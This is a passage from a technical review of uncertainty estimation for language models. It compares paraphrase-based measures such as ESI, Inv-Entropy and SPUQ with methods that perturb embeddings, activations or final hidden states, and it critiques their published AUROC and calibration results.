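The weight at each position is the entropy of the original distribution. In the example this is 0.80, so the position contributes 0.80 × 0.23 = 0.19. Li and colleagues chose this weight to reduce the influence of uninformative tokens such as "of", which the model can usually predict with near certainty. But it also reduces the influence of confident answers. Suppose a model gives Poland 0.99 and France 0.01, and a rewording changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The Hellinger distance is 0.77, but the original entropy is only 0.056, so the contribution is 0.04. ESI would rate this answer as less uncertain than the one in the table. This is a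 drawback in a method meant to catch answers that depend on wording, and the Jay-Z error is of roughly this kind. The weighting also means that ESI combines stability with ordinary output entropy, which predicts errors to some extent by itself.

Either a separate model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes five paraphrases of each question, or a simple program called Skip-One-Char makes ten copies with missing letters. Skip-One-Char picks each word with a probability of 0.3 and deletes one letter, always the third or later, leaving very short words unchanged. For example, "In which country was Marie Curie born?" might become "In whch country was Marie Curi born?"

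The main experiment used four models (Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral-Nemo 12B, and Llama 3 in 8B and 70B sizes) and five datasets. The strongest of the six baselines was SAR, the sampling method that weights tokens and answers by relevance. These are the AUROCs averaged over the four models, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Dataset | SAR | ESI, missing letters | ESI, paraphrases | Gain from paraphrases over SAR |
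| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | 73.5 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 1.36 |
| TriviaQA | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.86 |
| CoQA | 73.4 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 3.25 |
| AmbigQA | 72.8 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 3.48 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.7 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 3.68 |

Li and colleagues attribute the large gains on AmbigQA and TruthfulQA to the many questions in those datasets that have several acceptable answers. Sampling methods count variation among acceptable answers as uncertainty, whereas ESI should count only epistemic uncertainty. This fits the theory, but the gains on CoQA were almost as large, and they attribute those instead to its passages, which make each answer depend more on the input.

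The gains also vary a lot by model. With paraphrases, the average gain over the five datasets was 4.9 points for Llama 3 70B but 1.0 for Mistral-Nemo. A further test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 4B gave an average gain of about 1.2 points, compared with 2.7 in the main experiment. On CoQA with Qwen2.5, ESI did slightly worse than SAR. So ESI is usually better than SAR, but by a modest margin.

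ESI is fast because the model can process an existing answer in a single pass instead of writing new answers token by token. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, the missing-letters version took 0.067 seconds per question, compared with 0.197 for SAR and 0.301 for semantic entropy. Li and colleagues left the paraphrasing version out of this comparison because its running time depends on the size of the paraphrasing model, so the published speeds are for the version with the smaller gains. Reaching these speeds also requires white-box access or something close to it, because companies have recently restricted the probabilities that their interfaces return for user-supplied text.

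They also compared ESI with a method that uses more compute. It samples ten answers to each of ten paraphrases, groups all 100 answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the combined distribution. On TriviaQA, this method averaged 83.6 over the four models, slightly above ESI's 83.1. The same kind of entropy without paraphrases averaged 79.5. Rewording seems to account for much of the 4.1-point gap between the two entropy scores, but some of it could come from having more answers.

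### Drawing new answers to each wording

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept the total number of answers fixed to separate the effect of rewording from the effect of extra samples. For example, six answers could all be sampled from one wording, or three from each of two wordings, and so on up to one from each of six wordings.

Their uncertainty measure turns each answer into a vector and computes the total variance of the vectors, which is the average squared distance from their mean. An advantage of variance is that it splits exactly into two parts:

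total variance = variance between wordings + average variance within a wording

Suppose a model answers Poland four times to one wording of a question, and Poland twice and France twice to another. If we represent Poland by the vector (1, 0) and France by (0, 1), the mean vector is (1, 0) for the first wording and (0.5, 0.5) for the second.

- Within the first wording the variance is 0, and within the second it is 0.5, so the average is 0.25.
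- The overall mean is (0.75, 0.25). Each wording's mean is a squared distance of 0.125 from it, so the variance between wordings is 0.125.
- The total is 0.375, which is also the variance of all eight answers taken together.

Two models can have the same total variance for different reasons. If a model answers Poland twice and France twice to each of two wordings, its total variance is 0.5, all of it within wordings. If it always answers Poland to one wording and France to the other, the total is again 0.5, but all of it is between wordings. Calculating this split requires representing the answers as vectors. For these tests, Cox and colleagues derived the vectors from a graph of which answers entail one another.

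They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, repeated each experiment five times, and used the total variance to predict whether answers were correct. The AUROCs were:

| Wordings × answers to each | Total answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 6 | 6 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 82.9 | 68.2 |
| 3 × 2 | 6 | 84.3 | 68.9 |
| 6 × 1 | 6 | 84.9 | 69.6 |
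| 1 × 12 | 12 | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 87.4 | 71.1 |
| 6 × 2 | 12 | 86.4 | 72.0 |

On TriviaQA, six answers to six wordings did better than twelve answers to one wording, which is probably the clearest evidence that rewording adds information. The benefit isn't specific to the variance measure, since the score for semantic entropy also rose from 75.6 with one wording to 80.3 with six.

The gain on Natural Questions was smaller, 2.8 points against 5.9 with six answers. Plain entropy didn't gain at all there. Many of these questions are ambiguous, which may be part of the reason. A paraphraser has to pick a reading or preserve the ambiguity, and either way a change in the answer is weaker evidence of what the model knows.

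Cox and colleagues also tried stray tokens, different system messages and different temperatures. Paraphrasing helped most and didn't lower accuracy. Raising the temperature improved the AUROC too, but made the answers less accurate. (SPUQ avoids this cost by grading the answer given at the original temperature.)

They call the variance between wordings epistemic and the variance within a wording aleatoric. These labels don't match the definitions based on the true distribution. If a model doesn't know which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes, its answers may scatter in the same way whatever the wording, and all of that variance would count as aleatoric even though it comes from ignorance. The results suggest that this happens often. With four wordings and three answers to each, the variance within wordings predicted errors on TriviaQA almost as well (86.9) as the variance between them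 (87.0). If the variance within wordings reflected only questions with several valid answers, it should have predicted errors much less well.

### Base models and chat models

A base model has learned only to continue text, while a chat model has had further training, partly on human ratings of its responses. Cox and colleagues compared the two versions of Llama 2 7B, using twelve answers per question. Going from one wording to six raised the chat model's AUROC from 79.2 to 83.6 on TriviaQA and from 68.1 to 73.1 on Natural Questions. The base model's AUROC barely changed, from 87.5 to 88.1 on TriviaQA and from 77.8 to 77.9 on Natural Questions. They conclude that the base model's answers to a single wording already reflect its uncertainty, and that the later training makes a model more dependent on wording.

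To measure this dependence, they divide the variance between wordings by the total variance and call the result the prompt-sensitivity ratio. The ratio is above zero even for a model whose answers don't depend on wording, because the average of a few random answers varies by chance. The mean of n independent answers to one wording has 1/n of the variance of a single answer, so the baseline, which is the ratio for such a model, is about 1/n. In the Marie Curie example above, the ratio is 0.125/0.375 = 0.33 and the baseline is 0.25.

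| Wordings × answers to each | Baseline | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

The chat model's ratio is higher every time, but the formula may exaggerate the difference. To avoid dividing by zero when all twelve answers are the same, it adds 0.0001 to the top of the fraction and 0.0002 to the bottom. For a question like that, the ratio is 50%, far above the 16.7% baseline for two wordings, even though the wording had no effect on the answers. If the published figures are averages over questions, as they appear to be, a model that often repeats the same answer will look sensitive to wording. Chat models tend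 to repeat answers more because their extra training concentrates probability on fewer of them.

With six wordings, the baseline is 50%, so this problem does not arise, and the chat model leads by only about one percentage point. The AUROC figures are better evidence than the ratio for the difference between the two models.

### Working backwards from the answer: Inv-Entropy

Song and colleagues use Inv-Entropy to measure how varied the questions behind a given answer are, whereas the usual approach is to measure how much the answers to a given question vary. They argue that Inv-Entropy is more stable because quite different prompts often lead to similar answers.

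The method starts with ten wordings of a question (the original and nine paraphrases) and an answer to each. It defines two random walks over the wordings. In the question walk, the chance of moving from wording i to wording j is proportional to the similarity of the two questions. In the answer walk, it is proportional to the similarity of their answers. Both walks can also stay at the same wording, since every text is similar to itself.

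Taking one step of the answer walk and then one step of the question walk gives the probability of ending at wording i after starting from wording j. Song and colleagues treat this as P(xᵢ|yⱼ), the probability that question i lies behind answer j. The measure is

Inv-Entropy = −Σᵢ P(xᵢ|yᵢ) log P(xᵢ|yᵢ)

This conditional entropy uses only the question-answer pairs that belong together, whereas a full one would sum over every pair. It therefore depends on the probability that the two steps return to their starting point.

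Take four wordings, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.6 to the others, and let two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't:

| Answers to the four wordings | Probability of returning | Inv-Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Two of one kind, two of another | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| All different | 0.36 | 1.47 |

When the answers all differ, the answer step can't leave its starting point, so a return is more likely and the measure is higher.

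If the four wordings in the example were perfect paraphrases, with a similarity of 1 to one another, the question step would land on each with a probability of 0.25 wherever it started. Inv-Entropy would then be 1.39 whatever the answers were. The measure works only because the similarity model rates paraphrases as somewhat different, and how different they are affects the score. If the similarity between wordings is 0.95 and all four answers differ, Inv-Entropy is 1.40, which is lower than the 1.43 in the table for a question with looser paraphrases and only two distinct answers.

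The model answers each wording five times, because a single answer would not capture the randomness of sampling. The method then picks one of the five answers at random for each wording and computes the measure from those picks. It repeats both steps 30 times and averages the results. This requires 50 answers per question.

The main test used GPT-3.5 and five datasets, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC on all five:

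| Dataset | Inv-Entropy | Best method from earlier work | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 78.8 | 73.4 | 57.9 |
| SciQ | 74.0 | 72.6 | 67.9 |
| Natural Questions | 70.3 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| MMLU | 78.0 | 64.8 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K | 69.5 | 67.8 | 58.9 |

The standard errors are about 5 points, which is large for the 1,000 questions that Song and colleagues sampled from each dataset. Only the lead on MMLU is clearly larger than the standard error, and that lead is fragile. Inv-Entropy's AUROC on MMLU was 63.4 with a different model for comparing texts, and 60.4 with one answer per wording instead of five. On Llama 3.1 8B, Inv-Entropy led earlier methods by 5.5 points on TriviaQA but only by small margins on most of the other datasets, and on Natural Questions it scored slightly below a simple measure of word overlap.

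One of the baselines also looks wrong. Kernel language entropy, which refines semantic entropy by using degrees of similarity, had an AUROC between 33 and 36 on every dataset. An AUROC consistently that far below 50 means the measure ranks answers better than chance but in the wrong order, so its sign was probably reversed. With the opposite sign, its AUROC on TriviaQA would have been 66.7, still below Inv-Entropy's, but in a separate TriviaQA test at a temperature of 1.4 it would have been 84.5, above Inv-Entropy's 81.0.

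Song and colleagues also propose a test that needs no graded answers, called Temperature Sensitivity of Uncertainty. Raising the temperature makes a model's output more random, so a good uncertainty score should rise too. The test measures the percentage of questions for which the score rises at every step of a series of temperatures. On TriviaQA, Inv-Entropy was higher at a temperature of 1.4 than at 0.3 for 93% of questions, compared with 26% for semantic entropy. Inv-Entropy rose at every step through 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 for 19% of questions, compared with 4% for semantic entropy.

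These figures partly reflect how finely each score is graded. Semantic entropy takes only a few values when computed from a handful of answers, and a tie counts as a failure, though a tie is arguably the right result if a model gives the same answer at both temperatures. A more basic problem is that temperature doesn't change what a model has learned. A score that passes this test responds to randomness in the output but could still be a poor guide to which answers are right.

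### Rewording compared with sampling on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are several years old, and each study tested its own method. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) provide an independent check of 24 methods on four more recent models, with 500 questions per dataset. All 24 methods need only a model's text output. SPUQ and Inv-Entropy each used the original question and four rewordings, while the other sampling methods used five answers to the original question.

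Overall, they describe SPUQ's AUROC as competitive but not leading and place Inv-Entropy lower. On TriviaQA, though, the two rewording methods had the highest averages of the 11 sampling methods. Here they are alongside semantic entropy, kernel language entropy and EigV, a method that estimates how many distinct meanings a set of answers contains:

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Average |
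| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPUQ | 83.6 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 78.6 | 80.3 |
| Inv-Entropy | 79.7 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 77.4 | 79.9 |
| EigV | 80.8 | 82.7 | 75.1 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| Kernel language entropy | 83.4 | 83.7 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 78.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 81.0 | 82.4 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.8 |

SPUQ's lead over kernel language entropy grows from 0.2 points on the smallest model to 4.5 on GPT-5-mini. A likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, which answer almost 90% of these questions correctly, give much the same answer when given the same prompt repeatedly. Rewording the question then produces more variation to compare than repeated sampling does. ESI's largest gain also came on the largest model in its test.

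Rewording the prompt did worse than keeping it fixed, however, with the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. SPUQ scored 76.2 and Inv-Entropy 71.1, against 79.8 for the best method that keeps the prompt fixed. Qwen3 4B answers only about a quarter of these questions correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that a weak model's correct answers may be nearly as unstable as its wrong ones, which fits this result.

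Even on TriviaQA, another method that Wang and Zhang tested did better than rewording. It asks the model to list possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1, then combines five such lists. It averaged 84.0 over the same four models, 3.7 points above SPUQ. The two methods were graded on slightly different answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's own comparison of candidate answers contains information that rewording misses.

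### How the results depend on the paraphraser

A change in the answer counts against a model only if the meaning of the question stayed the same. Li and colleagues checked this with two judges: a model trained to recognise entailment, and Llama 3 70B, which they asked whether the two questions were equivalent. These are the shares of altered questions that each judge accepted:

| Alteration | Entailment model | Llama 3 70B |
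| --- | --- | --- |
| One letter missing from some words | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| One letter mistyped in some words | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| Paraphrase by DeepSeek-V2.5 | 91.6% | 99.0% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 71.7% | 98.0% |
| One word replaced with its antonym | 51.8% | 44.0% |

The judges disagree most about the paraphrases, and the disagreement matters. If failures are independent and each question has five paraphrases by DeepSeek-V2.5, the entailment model's figure implies that 36% of questions have at least one bad paraphrase. Llama 3 70B's figure implies 5%. Li and colleagues suspect that the entailment model is itself thrown off by rewording, which is plausible. But Llama 3 70B accepted 44% of the antonym versions, so it may be too lenient. (Some of those replacements may have been harmless.)

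Replacing words with antonyms changes the question's meaning, and it sharply lowered ESI's AUROC. A model that can answer both versions correctly should change its answer when "first" becomes "last", but ESI counts that change as uncertainty. ESI beat SAR with every other alteration in the table. Paraphrases by the weaker Llama 3 8B gave slightly worse results than those by DeepSeek-V2.5.

Paraphrases usually gave a higher AUROC than missing letters, even though missing letters preserved the meaning better on the entailment check and about equally well on the other check. Li and colleagues attribute this to how much of the wording changes. A question with a few missing letters keeps its word order and nearly all of its phrasing, so an answer that depends on a familiar phrase can stay the same.

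Deleting letters from more of the words didn't solve this. It made the results worse on most datasets, presumably because the questions became harder to understand, but improved them on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues suggest that some common misconceptions may also rest on causal links the model learned from its training text. These links would be less robust than the ones behind correct answers, but would still take a stronger disturbance than usual to break. If so, the improvement on TruthfulQA depends on wrong answers changing with less damage than right ones, which is a different property from stability under a change that preserves meaning.

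Inv-Entropy's results support the same conclusion. Besides ChatGPT's paraphrases, Song and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm that swaps keywords for related words or deletes them, then splices the resulting sentences together. In a question about which golfer won the British and US Opens in 1982, it changed "golfer" to "driver" in one version and "medalist" in another. These are poor paraphrases, but the algorithm's rewordings gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's on all three datasets in the comparison and with both models.

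The two methods use rewordings differently, which may explain why this seems to contradict the antonym test. ESI treats every shift as uncertainty, while Inv-Entropy accounts for how similar the questions are and its formula needs them to differ. The damaged questions also keep many of their clues. A model that firmly associates the 1982 British and US Opens with Tom Watson can give that answer even if the question says "driver", while a model with a weaker association may not. The algorithm may therefore test how much of a question a model can lose and still find the answer. This is useful for predicting errors, but it doesn't check whether the model's answer depends only on meaning.

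How much we can learn from an unchanged answer thus depends on how difficult the paraphrases are. Five near-copies of a question are a weak test. Yu and colleagues used a much harder one by training a paraphraser to cause errors, and its paraphrases made even GPT-5 fail some questions it had answered correctly. Many of those answers would presumably have seemed stable under ordinary paraphrasing.

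## Experiments that disturb the model's internal vectors

Researchers can avoid depending on a paraphraser by disturbing the answering model's vectors with random noise. They can repeat this with fresh noise as many times as they like. They can also make the noise as small as they like, which they can't do with a change in wording. They can even disturb text that the model wrote itself, such as the steps of a long calculation.

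The drawback is that people can't read a disturbed vector, whereas they can judge whether two wordings of a question mean the same thing. If noise slightly shifts the embedding of "Marie", the result is not the embedding of any word, and it may lie slightly nearer to "Maria" or "Pierre". If the answer then changes, the model may be unreliable, or the noise may have altered the question.

The experiments differ mainly in which vectors are disturbed. Noise added to the token embeddings passes through the whole model, while noise added to the upper layers passes through only part of it. A change to the final hidden state affects only the last step, which turns that state into probabilities.

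### Noise in the token embeddings

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Perturbation may Better Reflect the Uncertainty in LLM Reasoning*, try to find where a long chain of reasoning goes wrong. The model writes a full response, then processes the question and response again with every token's embedding slightly disturbed. Each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, so one pass gives a new probability for every token in the response.

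They use two scores. For the random score, they add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every component of every embedding, and repeat this 20 times:

random score of a token = variance of its log p over the 20 repeats

By the relation between noise and gradients derived earlier, this is roughly the squared gradient norm times a constant.

The adversarial score needs only one disturbance, which they choose to make the response less likely. Let E be all the embeddings and L the log probability of the whole response. Then

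E′ = E − 0.0001 × sign(∇L)

adversarial score of a token = log p given E − log p given E′

The method shifts every component of every embedding by 0.0001 in whichever direction lowers the probability of the response. The tokens whose probability falls the most get the highest scores.

In one of their examples, a puzzle about footballers, Alice the right midfielder swaps positions with Claire the goalkeeper. The model writes "Claire is now left midfielder", which should be "right midfielder". The token "midfielder" has a probability of 0.999 with or without noise, because little else could follow "left". The score therefore reflects how strongly the preceding text determines a token, even when that text contains a mistake.

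Another puzzle, about who is lying, suggests why adding noise can reveal more than probability alone. The model goes wrong when it writes that Vernell "is telling the truth". Adding noise lowered the probability of "telling" from 0.439 to 0.401. The probability of an earlier "she" was lower to begin with but fell only from 0.220 to 0.214, probably because the model could have worded that sentence in several ways with or without noise. A score based on probability would therefore flag "she" before "telling", and one based on the change in probability would reverse that order.

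To test the scores, Wen and colleagues collected 300 responses with wrong final answers for each combination of model and dataset. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response, and a human inspector agreed with its choice in 94% of the 180 responses checked. Only the first wrong sentence counts, because later errors may follow quite logically from it. These are the shares of responses in which that sentence was among the 10% with the highest scores:

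| Dataset and model | Adversarial score | Random score | Best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles, Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

MATH consists of competition problems, and the logic puzzles come from BIG-Bench Hard. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the adversarial score's lead is clear with Llama but not with Qwen on MATH. The best baseline on MATH with Llama was *TokUR*, which adds random noise to the model's weights. It also beat token probability and entropy, so disturbing the model seems to help even when the noise isn't added to the embeddings.

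Even the adversarial score misses the first wrong sentence more than half the time. In one case, Qwen correctly worked out that a tractor was the second oldest of five vehicles, but then listed it as the second newest. The wrong token scored higher than its immediate neighbours but lower than harmless words such as "ranking". An earlier version of the paper also notes that if a problem has several valid solutions, the scores may reflect a choice between them rather than a risk of error.

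The scores also work on newer models, though the evidence is more limited. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the adversarial score ranked the first wrong sentence in the top 10% for 32% of responses by gpt-oss-20b and 36% of those by Qwen3.5 27B, compared with 23% and 30% for the best baseline. These leads could be partly due to chance because the test used only 100 responses per model.

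A high adversarial score can also reveal a step that the model got right but could easily have gotten wrong. In one algebra problem, Llama correctly wrote 34/7, but when it rewrote the step from the same starting point, it replaced 34 with 32 or 38 six times out of ten. Wen and colleagues looked for such steps in error-free responses to questions that had drawn conflicting answers from the model. They had the model rewrite each flagged step ten times and recorded the error rate of the riskiest one. On MATH with Llama, this rate averaged 0.31 for steps flagged by the adversarial score, against 0.23 for the best baseline. With Qwen, it was 0.22 against 0.14.

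Both scores added little to the 12.8 seconds that Llama 3.1 8B took on average to write a response. The random score added 0.9 seconds. The adversarial score added 0.3 seconds and used about 3 GB of extra memory for the gradient. Rewriting each step several times would take far longer.

### A negative result on facts

The same scores do badly at finding false claims. Wen and colleagues tested them on FActScore, a benchmark where the task is to find the false claims in model-written biographies of well-known people. The scores had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68 across the three models. Graph Uncertainty, which samples several biographies and checks which claims recur, had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.89. With Qwen and Mistral, both noise scores did worse than every baseline, including plain token probability.

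Wen and colleagues suggest that false facts and bad deductions arise differently. A bad deduction conflicts with the text before it, so its probability may depend on small details of that text. A false fact, such as an invented date of birth, has no support in the text, so disturbing the text needn't affect its probability.

Another, simpler reason may be that a model that doesn't know a birth year spreads its probability over many years, and a tiny amount of noise barely changes the spread. This is like the model in the theory section that guesses between two answers whatever its hidden state is, and so gets the best possible gradient score. Sampling reveals that the model is guessing the birth year, because each new biography contains a different one.

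Most of the experiments on rewording used factual questions, and rewording helped there. Given this result, small noise in the embeddings is probably not a substitute for rewording. Noise this small leaves every word recognisable, so it doesn't change the cues that a guess depends on the way a paraphrase does.

### Noise in the feed-forward networks

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, use much larger disturbances and let the model write a new answer under each one. Their case study uses Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers. For each answer, they draw one vector of random numbers between 0 and 0.07 and add it to the activations (the numbers computed inside the feed-forward network) in layers 20 to 32, at every token. The model samples each answer at a temperature of 0.5. The confidence score is the entropy of the final results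 across ten answers, so it reflects both the noise and the sampling.

On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, the noise raised the AUROC from 71.56 to 76.14. The accuracy of the majority answer stayed about the same, at 24.1% with noise and 23.6% without.

This procedure is closer to asking several slightly different models the same question than to asking one model several versions of it. The noise vector doesn't depend on the question and stays the same throughout each answer, so adding it to a layer's activations has nearly the same effect as changing the layer's bias, a list of fixed numbers among the model's parameters.

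Liu and colleagues treat the altered models as samples from the parameter settings that might also have fitted the training data, the same idea that Schweighofer and colleagues applied to image classifiers. Liu and colleagues assume that models this close to the original are plausible, because training on so much data should leave little doubt about the parameters. The unchanged accuracy is consistent with this assumption.

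A comparison of shared and fresh noise supports this reading. Drawing fresh noise for every layer changes the model less coherently than using the same noise throughout, because each layer adds to the vector already there and independent noise partly cancels out. On GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B, fresh noise gave an AUROC of 80.2, compared with 82.7 for shared noise and 76.5 for no noise.

They also combined the noise with a change to the input, which allows a rough comparison between the two. The change was to shuffle the worked examples that precede the question in the prompt. These are the AUROCs with Llama 3.2 3B, where CSQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense:

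| Disturbance | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.5 | 70.7 | 77.4 |
| Shuffled examples | 76.1 | 72.1 | 78.3 |
| Noise | 82.7 | 72.8 | 78.5 |
| Both | 82.8 | 73.0 | 79.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that noise and shuffling are complementary. That seems right for TriviaQA, where the gain from using both is nearly the sum of the separate gains. On the other two datasets, adding shuffling to noise gives almost no further gain. Shuffling is also a mild change that leaves the question's wording intact, so the table doesn't show whether noise would add anything to real paraphrases.

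Across six models, the average gain from noise was 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gains are larger on GSM8K and CSQA because the model reasons through several steps, and the effects of the noise build up. This fits the results for embedding noise, which also did better on reasoning than on facts.

Part of the gain depends on tuning. The amount of noise was chosen for each model and dataset using graded answers, while the temperature stayed at 0.5. With a single noise level for Llama 3.2 3B, set relative to the size of its activations, the gain on GSM8K fell from 6.2 points to 3.4. Still, noise does seem to help in a way that a higher temperature can't. Without noise, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 no longer improved the AUROC on GSM8K, while adding noise at 0.8 did.

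Changing the uncertainty measure can improve AUROC more than adding noise does. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B Chat, noise raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 75.7 to 77.2, but entropy normalised for answer length reached 79.3 without noise.

The choice of layers made little difference. On CSQA, adding noise to the lower, middle, upper or all layers gave AUROCs between 69.1 and 70.7, compared with 67.6 without noise. (The paper attributes these figures to the 7B model, but two of them match the 13B model's figures in its main results, so one label is probably wrong.) One might expect the layer to matter more if the method worked by disturbing the model's representation of the question's meaning than if it simply produced a slightly different model.

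### Pushing the final hidden state: CCPS

The remaining two methods leave everything below the last step alone. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, push the final hidden state towards a different answer and record how the probabilities respond. Their method, CCPS, works as follows for each token of an answer:

1. Take the final hidden state h from which the model produced the token.
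2. Compute the gradient of −log p for that token with respect to h. This is the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest.
3. Move h in that direction by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units, and compute the output distribution each time.
4. Summarise the results as a list of features.

Some features, such as entropy and the probability of the chosen token, describe the original distribution. Others describe the distribution after each push or measure how far it is from the original. The features also include the gradient norm and the push distance at which another token becomes more probable than the chosen one, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues call epsilon-to-flip.

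A small neural network then turns the features into a probability that the answer is correct. It learns from the language model's graded answers to a large collection of existing question sets, in multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The methods described so far use graded answers at most to tune a few settings, whereas the CCPS network can learn any pattern in the features that predicts correctness, whether or not it relates to stability.

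The tests of CCPS covered four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The strongest competing methods were LitCab, which learns a correction to the model's output scores, and Calibration Tuning, which trains the model to judge its own answers. The table averages the published results over the four models. ECE is expected calibration error, and lower is better.

| Test set | Measure | LitCab | Calibration Tuning | CCPS |
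| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, multiple choice | AUROC | 72.0 | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| | ECE | 28.3 | 19.1 | 6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | AUROC | 65.5 | 54.5 | 74.2 |
| | ECE | 36.7 | 24.4 | 4.5 |
| MMLU, open-ended | AUROC | 64.3 | 66.2 | 68.4 |
| | ECE | 20.7 | 13.0 | 7.6 |

The gains are large for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but much smaller for open-ended questions, which are closer to those in the rewording experiments. On open-ended questions, Calibration Tuning had a higher AUROC than CCPS with two of the four models (70.9 against 69.3 with Llama 3.1 8B, and 69.3 against 66.6 with Qwen2.5 14B). CCPS still had the lowest calibration error on every model and test set. It also outputs a probability, so a user can choose a cutoff directly.

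It is less clear how much of this comes from the pushes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues analysed which features most influenced the predictions. The entropy of the original distribution, which involves no push, was consistently important. Many of the other leading features did come from the disturbed states, such as the gap between the top two tokens after a push. But the main results don't include the same network trained only on the original distribution, so they don't show how much the disturbed states add.

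The two kinds of feature also overlap, because moving the final hidden state only changes the inputs to the last matrix and the softmax. Suppose only two tokens are possible. Let m be the gap between their scores before the softmax, and D the distance between their rows in the output matrix. Then

epsilon-to-flip = m / D

If D is 0.5, an answer with a probability of 0.9 has a gap of 2.2 and flips after 4.4 units. An answer with a probability of 0.99 has a gap of 4.6 and flips after 9.2 units. With D fixed, epsilon-to-flip is just the answer's probability on a different scale. With a full vocabulary, it also depends on the positions of many other tokens' rows, so it may contain extra information, but not about how the model arrived at the hidden state.

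### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, also study the final hidden state, but calculate its stability from a formula instead of disturbing it. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the state can move, in any direction, before the output distribution changes by more than a set amount ε. It is

bound = ε / √( Σ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖² )

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is that token's row in the output matrix, and μ is the probability-weighted average of all the rows. The square root is the overall size of the probabilities' slopes with respect to the hidden state, so steeper slopes give a smaller bound.

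The formula relies on a straight-line approximation, which works only for small changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues set ε to 1, which is very large given that two distributions can differ by at most 1.41 on this measure. The bound is therefore useful for comparing predictions, but it doesn't give the distance at which the top token changes.

A larger bound is supposed to mean a more dependable prediction. However, the squared probabilities in the formula cause a problem. If every pair of rows is a distance of 1 apart, then:

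| Output distribution | Bound |
| --- | --- |
| Two tokens, 0.5 each | 2.8 |
| Two tokens, 0.9 and 0.1 | 7.9 |
| Two tokens, 0.99 and 0.01 | 71 |
| 100 tokens, 0.01 each | 14 |

Confidence raises the bound, but so does extreme uncertainty. When a model spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, no single probability can change much, so the distribution counts as more stable than one that gives an answer a probability of 0.9.

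The main experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, shows both effects. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the flatness of the distribution, so the predictions that looked most stable were those in which the model was least confident about the next token. Across 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, the correlation with flatness was only 0.08, and the bound instead rose with the gap between the top two tokens' scores, with a correlation of 0.62.

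The formula depends on more than probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues kept the distribution fixed and moved the rows of ten competing tokens closer to or further from the top token's row. In 90% of prompts, the bound changed in the expected direction, growing when the rows moved closer. This confirms the formula, but it doesn't show that the positions of the rows help predict errors.

They didn't measure an AUROC for correctness, and their other results give little reason to expect a good one. With ordinary prompts, the average bound was 772 for a group of MMLU questions that the model usually answered correctly, and 1,983 for a group that it answered correctly only 40% of the time. A few enormous values could distort these averages, but a confidence score should be higher for the easier group. On GSM8K, the average was also lower for the easier group, at 2,407 compared with 3,413 for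 the harder one.

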